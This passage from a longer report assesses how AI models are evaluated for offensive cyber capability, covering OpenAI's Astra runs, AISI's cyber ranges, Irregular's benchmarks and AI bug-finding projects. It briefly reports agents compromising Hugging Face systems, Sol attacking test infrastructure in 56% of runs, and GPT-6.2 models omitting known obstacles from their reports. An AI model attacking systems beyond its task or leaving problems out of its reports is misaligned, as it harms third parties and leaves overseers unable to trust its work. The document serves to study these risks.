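OpenAI retired VulnLMP before it released Astra in September 2026. It replaced the test with automated benchmarks and long runs supervised by its own security experts. The experts could intervene for safety and check the results, but they couldn't offer ideas, share their knowledge or influence the direction of the research.

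This rule makes the test much harder. OpenAI points out that in most AI-assisted vulnerability research, a person directs the agent to a part of the program they know well and stops it from following dead ends. GPT-5.5 and Sol had trouble deciding where to look and when to abandon a lead, and Astra had to make these decisions alone.

Astra ran in Codex, OpenAI's ordinary scaffold, at the "Ultra" reasoning setting and with up to 64 subagents. It had web access and received the target's source code, compiled copies of the program, some common analysis tools and a prompt stating the goal.

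In the browser run, Astra spent 29 hours finding several unknown vulnerabilities and building an attack that escaped the browser's sandbox, the restricted area that separates web pages from the rest of the computer. It could then run commands on the computer itself. The experts later discovered that the tested copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public version. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official stable release, which it did in another 12 hours.

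In the operating-system run, Astra took less than 12 hours to find several previously unknown vulnerabilities in a hardened kernel and give an ordinary user full control of the system.

OpenAI's two accounts of this run differ slightly. According to the system card, Astra used one of the vulnerabilities for the final attack, but *Path to Astra*, a post OpenAI published two days earlier, describes an attack that combined several. Both report the same outcome, but the difference matters for judging the task's difficulty because an attack that has to combine several bugs is usually harder to build.

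The two tests differ in most respects:

| | VulnLMP | Expert-led runs |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
| Published targets | Hardened programs, including browsers | A browser and an operating-system kernel |
| Scaffold | Research scaffold for many parallel investigations | Codex with up to 64 subagents |
| Guidance during the run | Supervised and redirected | Safety and validation only |
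| Running time | Several days | 29 + 12 hours; under 12 hours |
| Best result | Limited control over part of a program | Complete attacks on both targets |

Astra succeeded with less guidance than the earlier models had, so guidance can't explain its better results. The change of scaffold might explain part of the difference, and so might the choice of targets, because a browser or kernel with more undiscovered bugs would be easier to attack. Running Sol under Astra's rules on the same two targets would have shown how much of the improvement came from the model, but OpenAI reports no such run.

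#### The wrong browser build

The 29-hour result needed a second run because OpenAI wanted to test an attack on a browser as people actually use it, and the protections missing from the first run might have stopped the attack. OpenAI's report that GPT-5.5 and Sol had failed in VulnLMP also referred to programs in their standard configurations, so counting Astra's first success would have held the new model to a lower standard.

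An automatic check might well have accepted the first attack, because it could confirm that commands had run on the computer. It would have detected the missing protections only if someone had thought to compare the test copy with the public version. The faulty tasks in Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench were similar, in that the grader worked as designed but the set-up around it was wrong.

The second run makes the result much more convincing but makes the total running time of 41 hours harder to interpret. If Astra had started with the official release, it might have needed less time, because it wouldn't have built an attack for the wrong version. It might also have needed more, because it wouldn't have had a working attack on the easier version to start from.

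The browser run also may not have been fully autonomous. Astra reached the final result in two stages, and between them a person noticed the problem and gave it a new goal. As far as OpenAI reports, the person added no technical advice, so Astra still did the research alone. But without the new goal, it would have stopped with an attack that might not have worked on the public version.

#### Web access and isolation

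Web access makes the test more realistic, since human researchers use the web too, but it also makes it harder to know how much of a discovery was Astra's own. OpenAI reports that the vulnerabilities were previously unknown, but Astra could have got the idea that led to one of them from public discussions of similar bugs.

Security tests need strict isolation because agents that can reach outside systems can also harm them. In July 2026, agents in another OpenAI security test compromised systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

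OpenAI later built a test of whether a model would attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of doing its assigned task. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried to in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. This makes it more likely that Astra also reached its goals by legitimate means in the expert-led runs, but OpenAI cautions that not failing these tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

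### How much two successes can show

OpenAI reports that its experts supervised "several" evaluations on targets "including" a browser and a kernel, but it describes only these two. If there were others, Astra may have failed on them. Two successes on two targets would suggest a much higher success rate than two successes on ten.

Even a perfect record on two targets would leave the success rate very uncertain. If Astra succeeded on a share *p* of similar targets, it would succeed on two random ones with probability *p*². This is 5% when

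*p* = √0.05 = 0.22

A model that could attack fewer than one in four such targets would still have a 5% chance of succeeding on both. The experts presumably didn't choose their targets at random, so the uncertainty is even larger.

OpenAI doesn't report the cost either, but a rough estimate is possible. In AISI's simulated company network, Astra's median run cost $429 for 42.6 hours, or about $10 an hour. If each of 64 subagents had cost as much and worked throughout, the browser attack would have cost about

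64 × 41 × $10 = $26,000

and the kernel attack just under $8,000. The real figures could be lower, because some subagents may have been idle, or higher, because the reasoning setting may have used more tokens. Either way, knowing the cost would help in judging how many people could afford to repeat the work.

Human experts didn't attempt the same targets under the same conditions, so it is hard to separate Astra's skill from the difficulty of the targets. If a good team had also broken into the kernel within a day or two, the result would mean that Astra can automate skilled work. If several teams had failed after a month, it would mean that Astra can do something most experts can't.

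Most of the other evidence is private. OpenAI withholds the product names, exact configurations and attack methods because people may still be using the vulnerable software. This is a good reason for secrecy while the maintainers prepare patches, but it means outsiders cannot check whether the targets were as well protected as OpenAI believes. Astra also wrote vulnerability reports and patches, and OpenAI sent its findings to the maintainers, who can at least confirm that the bugs are real. OpenAI could publish the trajectories with little added risk after the patches are released.

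OpenAI was also judging its own models, and it had incentives both to overstate and to understate their abilities. A dramatic result advertises a model's ability, but a Critical rating led OpenAI to delay parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its safeguards. The company could avoid similar delays by concluding that GPT-5.5 and Sol were below Critical, and it based that conclusion partly on unpublished runs.

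#### A comparison on the same targets

Another internal test, Sandbox Bench, avoids some of these problems. It has 22 challenges based on software similar to what OpenAI uses in its own systems, and all but one involve zero-days. The agent receives the source code and has to retrieve a protected value, which an automatic check can confirm.

On Sandbox Bench, Astra succeeded on ten of the 22 targets and Sol on one. If the two models were equally good, a difference this large would occur at most about 1% of the time. This result is therefore better evidence than the expert-led runs that Astra improved on Sol at exploiting unknown vulnerabilities. However, OpenAI doesn't explain how it chose the targets, and many are probably easier to exploit than a complete browser.

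Astra's results also varied by type of software. It succeeded on four of the five runtimes (software that executes other programs), but only five of the 14 file readers and one of the three network filters. These groups are too small for precise comparisons. Still, the full results are a useful corrective to the two expert-led successes because they include Astra's failures, which make up more than half of the targets.

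### The decision to rate Astra Critical

In early August 2026, OpenAI's tests of Astra, then in development, showed large improvements in coding and cybersecurity. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that it could no longer rule out the Critical level. After more tests, it concluded on 1 September that Astra was its first Critical model.

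The expert-led runs were the most direct evidence, but OpenAI also relied on several benchmarks. One, SRE-Bench, tests whether agents can work out how a program functions without its source code. Astra solved 99.2% of the 262 tasks in at least one of four attempts, compared with 68.7% for Sol. OpenAI also cited the perfect ExploitBench score, despite its concerns about contamination.

This evidence fits some parts of the Critical definition better than others. Astra produced working exploits for unknown vulnerabilities, and the results on the official browser and the hardened kernel are strong evidence that it could do so against real, well-protected software. It also worked almost entirely alone, and OpenAI's plain-language summary of the threshold requires only that nobody guide "each step". However, the formal definition allows no human intervention at all, and the new instruction in the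 browser run could count as intervention under a strict reading.

The word "many" is the hardest part to establish. OpenAI describes two successful targets, and Sandbox Bench adds ten smaller ones. Irregular tested Astra independently and found that it could consistently exploit serious vulnerabilities in a range of systems, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's results, though the two companies may have used different targets, budgets or definitions of "hardened". Astra also had web access in OpenAI's runs but no public internet access in Irregular's.

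The published evidence shows that Astra can attack some hardened systems, but it is less clear that it can attack many. Rating it Critical was still reasonable, even if a wrong rating meant some unnecessary delays and restrictions. If Astra was already capable of ten or 20 more successful attacks, waiting to see them might have led OpenAI to release a dangerous model without enough protection.

### GPT-6.2 Astra

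The next version of Astra also reached the threshold. OpenAI rated both GPT-6.2 Astra and the lighter GPT-6.2 Sol as Critical in its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November.

According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra ran its own code in 53.5% of attempts on OpenAI's set of vulnerabilities from June to August 2026, compared with 50.5% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. If the set still has 20 vulnerabilities, Astra's 22-point gain is equivalent to going from never succeeding to always succeeding on four or five of them. The newer models may have seen some of these vulnerabilities in training.

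Other evidence suggests a smaller improvement. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi interprets the results as a moderate gain overall and notes that Irregular's tests showed no improvement over GPT-6 Astra. Infobae reports that Irregular's 15 hardest challenges remained unsolved.

Both GPT-6.2 models are also more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of their reports. This matters especially for multi-day research, where a reviewer may have time to read only the agent's summary. For example, an agent might find that its target lacks some protections and not report it. In GPT-6 Astra's browser run, OpenAI's experts did not discover that protections were missing until after the attack had succeeded.

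## Long runs by independent evaluators

A developer that tests its own model chooses the targets and decides which results to publish. Two outside evaluators, AISI and Irregular, have designed their own long security tasks for agents. AISI uses simulated company networks, while Irregular uses mostly real software and devices. Both found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra performed much better than its GPT-5.6 Sol. On AISI's hardest network, Sol failed every time and Astra succeeded in every run it completed. On Irregular's test of real systems, Sol solved 34 of 226 challenges and Astra solved 86.

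The evaluators still depend on developers for access. Irregular worked with OpenAI on its evaluation, and AISI tested OpenAI's models with their cybersecurity safeguards switched off, which the public can't do.

### Networks built for testing

AISI first adapted public "capture the flag" challenges, in which a player breaks into a small system to find a hidden piece of text. Ghanem (2025) explains in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that these were too simple and unrealistic for advanced models and represented defensive monitoring poorly. AISI therefore began building cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with several operating systems and a realistic layout.

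In a range, the agent starts with a connection to the network and a goal. It has to explore the network, work out which machines matter and gain access to them one after another. Unlike CyberGym, which requires a single crash, a range also tests whether an agent can keep track of what it has learned over many hours and recover when part of its plan fails.

The designers of most of AISI's ranges deliberately included a route to the goal. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the ranges as networks whose vulnerabilities form a chain of steps. These ranges have no defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off an alarm, so an agent doesn't need to avoid detection.

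### The Last Ones

The range with the longest public record is The Last Ones, a small, weakly defended company network of about 20 machines in four sections. The planted route has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps of AISI's range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows "unprecedented" attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* quotes AISI's caveat that the model had network access and explicit instructions to attack. A newer version completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. The same article credits GPT-5.5 with three completions, whereas Axios had earlier reported two.

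Ten attempts are too few to show that the newer Mythos Preview was better. If the two versions were equally good, a difference at least as large as 3 versus 6 would occur more than a third of the time. The newer version also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts, which is some evidence that it was better.

#### Counting steps

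AISI also records how many of the 32 steps each run completes, so it can compare models that never reach the end. For example, the open model GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, while another open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, fell short of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The average number of steps and the share of completed runs can give quite different impressions of progress. Suppose a model has the same chance *q* of passing each step, and its first failure ends the run. Its chance of completing the range is *q*³², and the average number of steps it completes is

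*q* + *q*² + … + *q*³²

With a *q* of 96.3%, the model finishes 30% of its runs and completes 18 steps on average. With a *q* of 98.4%, it finishes 60% and averages 25 steps. Doubling the completion rate therefore adds only about a third to the average step count. It is better to compare strong models by completion rate and weak ones by step count.

Some steps are much harder than others. GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11, where it stalled. AISI notes that the record of steps doesn't show why a model stalls. The model may lack the security skills for the next step, or it may be unable to sustain a long plan. Starting new runs just past the step that stopped the model would help separate the two explanations, because a model that lacked only the skill for that step should then make progress again.

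For the same reason, the step count doesn't measure human working time. An average step would take an expert about 38 minutes (20 hours divided by 32), but one step might take five minutes and another half a day.

#### The effect of the token budget

AISI limits each run to 100 million tokens and plots completed steps against tokens used, so the chart also shows how each model would have done with a smaller budget. If a model's line is still rising at the limit, more tokens would probably have taken it further. This was the pattern in AISI's comparison of token budgets, described in the first section.

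A run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The price of one Opus run would therefore cover 71 full DeepSeek runs. The extra runs would help if DeepSeek's failures were mostly due to chance, but not if it always stalled at the same step.

### Zero Energy

In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported results from a harder range with no planted route. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the range with help from the security company SpecterOps. The designers chose defences based on how an attacker might proceed, and experts reviewed the design. According to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, reviewers from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's cybersecurity agency, found no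 complete route to the goal.

According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the aim was to test whether a model could find a route by itself in a network like Zero Energy. The network belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research, and it has separate areas for general business, management and research. Its protections include automated security software on the machines, signed or encrypted internal traffic and a dedicated computer for administrators.

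Each agent started on a machine connected to the network but had no login details. It had to gain administrative control of the research area's Windows systems and prove it by supplying a value derived from the administrator's password. AISI told the agents this goal but gave no hints. The agents had no internet access, and AISI monitored them separately to keep them within the test, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*.

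| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

A twelfth GPT-6 Astra run ended early because of an unrelated infrastructure fault. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve the range. The Astra models solved the range the first time AISI used it.

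Both Astra models cost roughly $10 an hour, so GPT-6.2 Astra was cheaper mainly because it finished sooner. Its median run used 73.1 million tokens, about three quarters of the limit for The Last Ones.

Many headlines gave the time of GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which cost about $50 and took 5 hours and 18 minutes, only about a third of the median time. Fastest times are also a poor basis for comparing models, because a model with more runs has more chances of a quick one. Some reports compared the five hours with the five months of preparation. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) rightly objects that this compares attacking a network with building one. A fair comparison would need a human team attacking Zero Energy from the same starting point.

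Zero Energy had no planted route, so there was no list of steps to count, and a run either reached the goal or failed. AISI considers it significantly harder than The Last Ones but can't say by how much. Both Astra models reached the goal in every completed run, which saturated the range on its first use and left only time and cost to separate them.

#### Forming and testing hypotheses

AISI was struck by how the Astra models worked. According to the technical report, they formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them and combined what they learned from different systems. They also built new tools and repaired broken ones.

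AISI saw the Astra models form hypotheses and test them by changing one factor at a time, rather than trying known techniques until one worked. It describes the result as "original and experimental security research". This approach is slower when a known technique would work, but it is the only one of the two that works when none would. Even a wrong hypothesis provides information that helps with the next one.

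AISI hadn't seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. But those ranges had planted routes, so models had less need for it, and some earlier models might have worked the same way on a harder network. The best comparison is with GPT-5.6 Sol, because it attempted the same range. If Sol also formed sensible hypotheses but tested them badly, the improvement was in carrying out experiments. If it only tried known methods one after another, the improvement was in knowing when to experiment.

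Counting the hypotheses in each run, as Zhang and colleagues did for bug searches, would make such comparisons more precise. On a range, it would be especially useful to measure the share of experiments that changed the agent's plan, since an agent that runs many experiments and ignores the results isn't doing research.

#### How much 12 successes in a row can show

Even a perfect record doesn't prove that a model always succeeds. If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on Zero Energy is *p*, and its runs are independent, its chance of 12 successes in a row is *p*¹². This is 5% when

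*p* = 0.05^(1/12) = 0.78

With 12 successes in 12 runs, the true success rate is above about 78% at 95% confidence, because any lower rate would make 12 successes in a row less than 5% likely. For *n* successes in *n* runs, the lower bound is 0.05^(1/*n*), which gives 76% for GPT-6 Astra's 11 completed runs. Counting its interrupted run as a failure would lower the bound to 66%.

By the same reasoning, if GPT-5.6 Sol also had 12 runs and failed all of them, its true success rate would be below 22% at 95% confidence. The difference between Sol and the Astra models would then be too large to be due to chance. But this result applies only to the budget and instructions that AISI used, and AISI acknowledges that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting.

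These bounds all apply to one network. Further successes on Zero Energy would raise the 78% bound but provide little evidence about how many other networks GPT-6.2 Astra could break into. For that question, the 12 runs count as a single observation. A model that could reliably break into one company network in 20, and never into the others, would still have a 5% chance of a perfect record on a network chosen at random. To get a useful estimate, AISI would need to test many different networks, even if it ran the model only once or twice on each.

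#### Conditions that made the attack easier

AISI switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies to the public versions of its models. This is reasonable in a test of what the models can do, but the results don't show what a member of the public could get them to do.

Zero Energy had automated protection but no security team, human or AI, to investigate an alarm or shut the intruder out. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run lasted more than 15 hours, which would give an attentive team a long time to respond. AISI's result doesn't show whether the model could have avoided notice or finished before such a team reacted.

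Some of the defences were also weaker than they could have been. AISI turned off a group of Windows protections because they didn't work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked updates from September 2026 onwards. Diario TI reports that AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, so the software was at least ten weeks out of date.

The most serious problem was an error in the network's router, which AISI's review had missed. It let the models reach internal systems without first breaking into the external machines. They still had no login details, but AISI calls this a position of "assumed compromise", Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The test therefore shows that the models could take control once inside the network, but not that they could have broken in from outside.

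The effect of this error is hard to estimate. Real networks have configuration errors too, and an attacker who finds one will use it. But if getting in would have been the hardest part, correcting the router might sharply reduce the success rate. AISI plans to strengthen the network's isolation and run separate tests starting outside and inside the network. Comparing their success rates should show how much the error helped.

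Other differences from a real company could have made the simulation easier or harder to attack. Zero Energy was small and had no cloud services, ordinary users or old, forgotten systems. A real network would take longer to explore but would usually offer more ways in. AISI notes that a better scaffold, a larger budget or help from a person might improve the results, which it calls "a floor, not a ceiling". That is a fair description of the models' ability in the simulation, but they might do worse against a company with a good security team.

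In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warns against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But he notes that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. Help Net Security reports that he considers it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some UK company networks on their own. He bases this partly on the security practices the NCSC commonly sees.

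AISI concluded that its results support OpenAI's decision to rate the Astra models Critical, particularly under the criterion that a model can devise and carry out a new attack given only a general goal. The behaviour in the trajectories fits that criterion well, but it is more debatable whether the target was "hardened", as the criterion also requires, because of the router error and the missing protections.

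### FrontierCyber

Irregular's benchmark, FrontierCyber, avoids some of the problems of a simulation by using real systems. Help Net Security's *Scoring AI hackers when there is no answer key* describes its design, which took six months to build. The targets include phones, databases, online services and networks, generally with their normal defences in place. Irregular plants no bugs. It gives the agent a security goal and a starting point, but no hints about where to look. Some challenges use older software versions with known vulnerabilities to test whether an agent can exploit a published bug.

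Before any model attempts a challenge, Irregular rates it as Easy, Medium, Hard or Elite. The rating depends on factors such as the programming language, how much of the code the agent can see, how many people have already searched it for bugs, how many steps a working attack would take and how strong the defences are. To rate a device, Irregular starts with the rating for similar software, such as a browser, and adjusts it for the device's settings and the goal.

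GPT-6 Astra solved 38% of the 226 challenges, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 15%. With this many challenges, the 23-point difference has a 95% margin of about 8 points, so chance can't explain it. Irregular also reports the results by band:

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Astra improved most on the Easy challenges. Its successful runs were also substantially cheaper than Sol's, assuming the same price per token.

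The ratings predicted the results poorly. Both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, and Sol did slightly worse on Easy challenges than on either. Part of this may be chance, since even with 100 challenges in each band, the difference between Astra's 30% on Medium and 39% on Hard would have a margin of error of about 13 points. But the ratings may also reflect what people find difficult. An agent, for example, may have little trouble with a code base that a person would find tedious to read. Irregular treats the ratings as predictions to compare with the results, and these results suggest that the boundary between Medium and Hard needs adjusting.

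Astra solved no Elite challenges, which is consistent with Irregular's conclusion that its abilities did not extend to fully hardened targets. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of Elite challenges. If there were ten, for example, a model with a true success rate of 26% would still have a 5% chance of solving none.

Irregular switched off the browser's sandbox for one challenge, in which Astra found an unknown vulnerability in the browser's JavaScript engine and used it to run its own code. Irregular notes that, with the usual settings, an attacker would need a further vulnerability to get out of the sandbox. OpenAI's own browser run went further, ending with a complete attack on the official release.

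### CyScenarioBench and shorter tasks

Irregular's CyScenarioBench has ten long scenarios in which an agent must plan an attack, carry out its stages and recover from failures. Astra's average success rate was 59%, compared with 27% for Sol. Astra also solved one scenario that no OpenAI model had solved before.

Astra solved nine of the ten scenarios at least once, so an attacker who could retry would do much better than 59%. But ten scenarios is a small sample, and the results could be quite different on another set.

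The difference between the two models was smaller on Irregular's shorter tasks, where Sol was already strong. Astra averaged 100% in simulated network attacks, compared with Sol's 94%, and 100% in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, where Sol averaged 85%. Both models scored much lower on evasion tasks, which involve avoiding detection, with Astra at 52% and Sol at 51%.

The evasion result is especially relevant to Zero Energy, where nobody was watching for intruders. If Astra got much better at breaking into systems but barely better at staying unnoticed, its success on Zero Energy would be a poor guide to its chances against a good security team. The evidence is limited, because there are only 22 shorter tasks in total, but it supports the NCSC's caution.

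### Trusting a score without an answer key

Zero Energy and most of FrontierCyber have no answer key, because nobody knows in advance how an agent might reach the goal. An answer key normally lets a grader check a solution and proves that one exists.

Complete success is still fairly easy to check, even if the grader doesn't know what steps the agent took. The task can require the agent to return a secret value it couldn't guess, or to bring the system into a state that a program can recognize. AISI asked for a single value on Zero Energy, and Irregular uses both methods.

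The secret value shows that the agent reached the goal, but not that the test worked as intended. The agents on Zero Energy returned the correct value even though the router gave them an easier start. Similarly, GPT-6 Astra's first browser attack in OpenAI's test worked on a copy that lacked some protections. An agent could also get the value from a leak in the test harness. People therefore have to check how the agent succeeded as well as the value it returned.

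Partial progress is harder to grade, so Irregular places markers in the target system, such as unusual files and database entries, that an agent could see only by getting past a defence. For example, a phone's browser shouldn't be able to see which other apps are installed, so Irregular installs an app with a unique name. If that name appears in the model's reasoning, the agent has almost certainly got past the browser's restrictions.

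Finding the name is strong evidence of a breach, but not finding it proves little, because the agent may have seen the name without writing it down or may have got past a different limit. Irregular also has human experts judge the runs and a scoring agent assess the transcripts, using standards based on examples that experts have graded. The scoring agent may share the experts' mistakes, as the SEC-bench Pro judge probably did when it rejected crashes outside the expected files, so the count of complete successes is more trustworthy than the partial scores.

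If an agent claims to have found a new vulnerability, the software's maintainers can check it. Irregular is reporting Astra's discoveries to the organisations responsible for the affected products. Their confirmation would show that the bugs are real, but not that the agent's attack had met the goal of the challenge.

When a challenge has no known solution, a failure is harder to interpret than a success. Some of the 140 FrontierCyber challenges that Astra didn't solve may be impossible. If half of them were, Astra would have solved 86 of 156 possible challenges, or 55% instead of 38%. The same problem applies to a single range. If every model had failed on Zero Energy, AISI couldn't have told whether the models were too weak or the network had no way in. The Astra models' success showed that there was a way in, which made Sol's failures much more informative.

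The comparison between Astra and Sol is more reliable than either score alone because both models attempted the same challenges. Irregular freezes the software versions, settings, goals and scoring rules in a dated snapshot and compares scores only within it. Otherwise, a model tested in September might beat one tested in June simply because someone had published a useful bug in the meantime.

Even if both models are tested on the same software snapshot, Astra's training may have included reports of bugs published after Sol's training ended, which would give it an advantage. This can't explain the zero-days that Astra found and Sol missed, since nobody had published those. Listing the challenges solved with zero-days separately from those solved with known bugs would show how much of the 52-challenge gap came from new discoveries.

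## Results on real software projects

A maintainer who receives a bug report must decide whether the problem is real, whether it endangers anyone and how to fix it without breaking something else. Benchmarks leave out most of this work. In three searches of maintained software with published counts, maintainers confirmed between 11% and 63% of the reported vulnerabilities. In the most striking case of longer coding work, one engineer and dozens of agents translated a program of half a million lines into another programming language in 11 days, but the engineer works for the company that makes the model.

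### Planted bugs in real programs

The AI Cyber Challenge falls between a benchmark and real use. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the contest from 2023 to 2025 for systems that find and repair vulnerabilities without human help. The organisers planted bugs in copies of real programs, so they knew how many there were to find. According to *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), the organisers wrote most of these bugs by hand, inspired by old ones, to avoid contamination.

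DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the seven finalists together found 54 of the 63 planted bugs (86%) and repaired 43 (68%). In the semifinal a year earlier, the systems found 22 (37%) and repaired 15 (25%), according to DARPA (2024). Some accounts of the final give 77% and 61% because DARPA at first counted 70 planted bugs.

The rise from 37% to 86% is a rough guide to progress at best, because the semifinal used different bugs in only five code bases and the systems ran in a much more restrictive environment. Both figures also count a bug as found if any team's system found it. A single system found far fewer. *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain* (Sheng, Woodcock and colleagues, 2025) reports that the fourth-placed system found 28 vulnerabilities, six of them zero-days. If the other 22 were all bugs planted for the final, that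 system found 35% of the planted bugs.

Many of the planted bugs were not especially hard. Under ideal conditions, Zhang and colleagues found 34 of the 63 with ordinary fuzzing. Claude Code, running a model from early 2025, repaired 33 when they gave it a PoC for each bug.

Keeping a complicated system running for 143 hours without human intervention was the harder part. Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points against 219.4 for the runner-up, largely because the systems in second and third place stopped working partway through. Another system produced more than 1,200 proofs of concept for a single bug and then crashed. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a system that reliably applied basic techniques would have finished in the top three.

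The finalists also found 18 real vulnerabilities that nobody had planted, and supplied patches for 11. DARPA puts the average cost at about $152 per task, but its *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that a "task" is any successful submission, including a PoC, a patch or a correct verdict on someone else's bug report. The teams spent $359,000 in total on computing and models, or about $5,000 for each of the 72 distinct vulnerabilities, planted and real.

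Even this figure excludes the people who built the systems and those who have to check the patches. Zhang and colleagues spent two person-weeks manually reviewing the patches from their own experiments.

### FuzzingBrain V2

The team that came fourth has since built a new system and run it on software in current use. *FuzzingBrain V2* (2026) describes the system, which is a chain of agents. The first lists suspicious places in the code and deliberately includes too many. The second, the verifier, rejects those it is certain are harmless. The third works alongside a fuzzer to write an input that crashes the program, and the system reports a bug only if there is a crash.

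In C programs containing the contest's 40 planted bugs, the agents listed 1,277 suspected bugs. The verifier passed 96 of them, and the system found 36 of the 40 planted bugs. When the researchers removed the verifier, the system found only 30, and most searches of a whole code base ran out of time because suspected bugs piled up. False alarms therefore made the system miss real bugs, even before a person reviewed any of its findings.

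The first FuzzingBrain found 14 of these 40 bugs in the contest, but the comparison favors V2 because it used newer models and the researchers told it which test program and sanitizer would expose each bug. With similar help, ordinary fuzzing found 30 of the 40 in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, although they allowed up to six hours per run and counted a bug if any of three runs found it. V2's improvement over a good fuzzer is probably much smaller than its improvement over the first version.

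The paper's abstract and detailed table give different counts of the zero-days found in real software. The abstract claims 29 in 12 projects, all confirmed and fixed. The table lists 41 zero-days in 19 projects and shows that maintainers had acknowledged 26 and fixed 23. Those 26 also come from 12 projects, so the abstract may give a later count that leaves out the unconfirmed findings.

According to the table, maintainers confirmed 63% of the reports. The other 15 may still be valid, because maintainers in each of the 19 projects had acknowledged either all of the reports or none, which looks more like slow replies than rejections. However, "confirmed" means only that maintainers acknowledged the problem and were tracking it, and the most common type of bug was the null pointer dereference, which usually only crashes the program.

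The researchers budgeted about $200 per project. They do not report how many hours they or the maintainers spent on triage (deciding which reports are real and urgent), or how many projects they searched without finding anything.

### Cloudflare's fifty repositories

Cloudflare, a company that protects and speeds up websites, tried Claude Mythos Preview on more than fifty of its own repositories. Before it had access to this model, Cloudflare had started by pointing an ordinary coding agent at a repository and asking for vulnerabilities (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). The agent always reported some, but it examined very little of the code.

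A coding agent usually follows one idea at a time, which works well for fixing a known bug. But finding unknown bugs requires testing thousands of ideas across the code. Cloudflare estimates that one session, even with subagents, usefully covers perhaps 0.1% of a 100,000-line repository. The context window then fills up, and compaction may discard early findings.

Cloudflare therefore built a scaffold that divides the search into eight stages:

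1. **Reconnaissance:** agents read the repository, describe its structure and draw up a list of search tasks.
2. **Hunting:** about fifty agents at a time each look for one kind of attack in one area, and can compile and run PoCs.
3. **Validation:** a separate agent with a different prompt tries to disprove each finding, and cannot report any of its own.
4. **Gap-filling:** areas that the hunters covered poorly go back into the queue.
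5. **Deduplication:** findings with the same root cause become one.
6. **Tracing:** for a bug in shared code, agents check whether an outsider's input can reach it in each program that uses that code.
7. **Feedback:** each reachable bug leads to new searches in the programs it affects.
8. **Reporting:** an agent writes up the result in a fixed format.

Cloudflare considers tracing the most important stage. Suppose a shared piece of code crashes when it receives a name longer than 1,000 letters, but the only website that uses it cuts every name to 50. A proof of concept that calls the code directly will prove the bug is real, but no visitor to the website can trigger it.

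The validation stage removed many false alarms that the hunting agents missed when they checked their own work. Cloudflare also found that the model did better when one agent checked whether the code was faulty and another checked whether an attacker could reach the fault. Both observations are plausible, and FuzzingBrain V2's experiment without a verifier supports the first. But Cloudflare doesn't publish results with and without each stage, so the sizes of these effects are unknown.

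Other frontier models running in the same scaffold as Mythos Preview found "a fair number" of the same bugs, but they tended to stop after describing a bug. Mythos Preview could combine several minor bugs into one serious attack and prove that it worked. Its reports were also less hedged and easier to accept or dismiss. This suggests that much of the success in finding bugs came from the scaffold, while the newer model was better at showing which bugs mattered.

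Repairs were less reliable. When Cloudflare let the model write its own patches, a few fixed the original bug but broke something else that depended on the code.

Cloudflare doesn't report the number of findings, the false-positive rate, triage hours or cost. It also sells the kind of protection the post recommends. Its account is useful for understanding how to organise a search, but not for judging how productive the search was.

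### Two reports to curl

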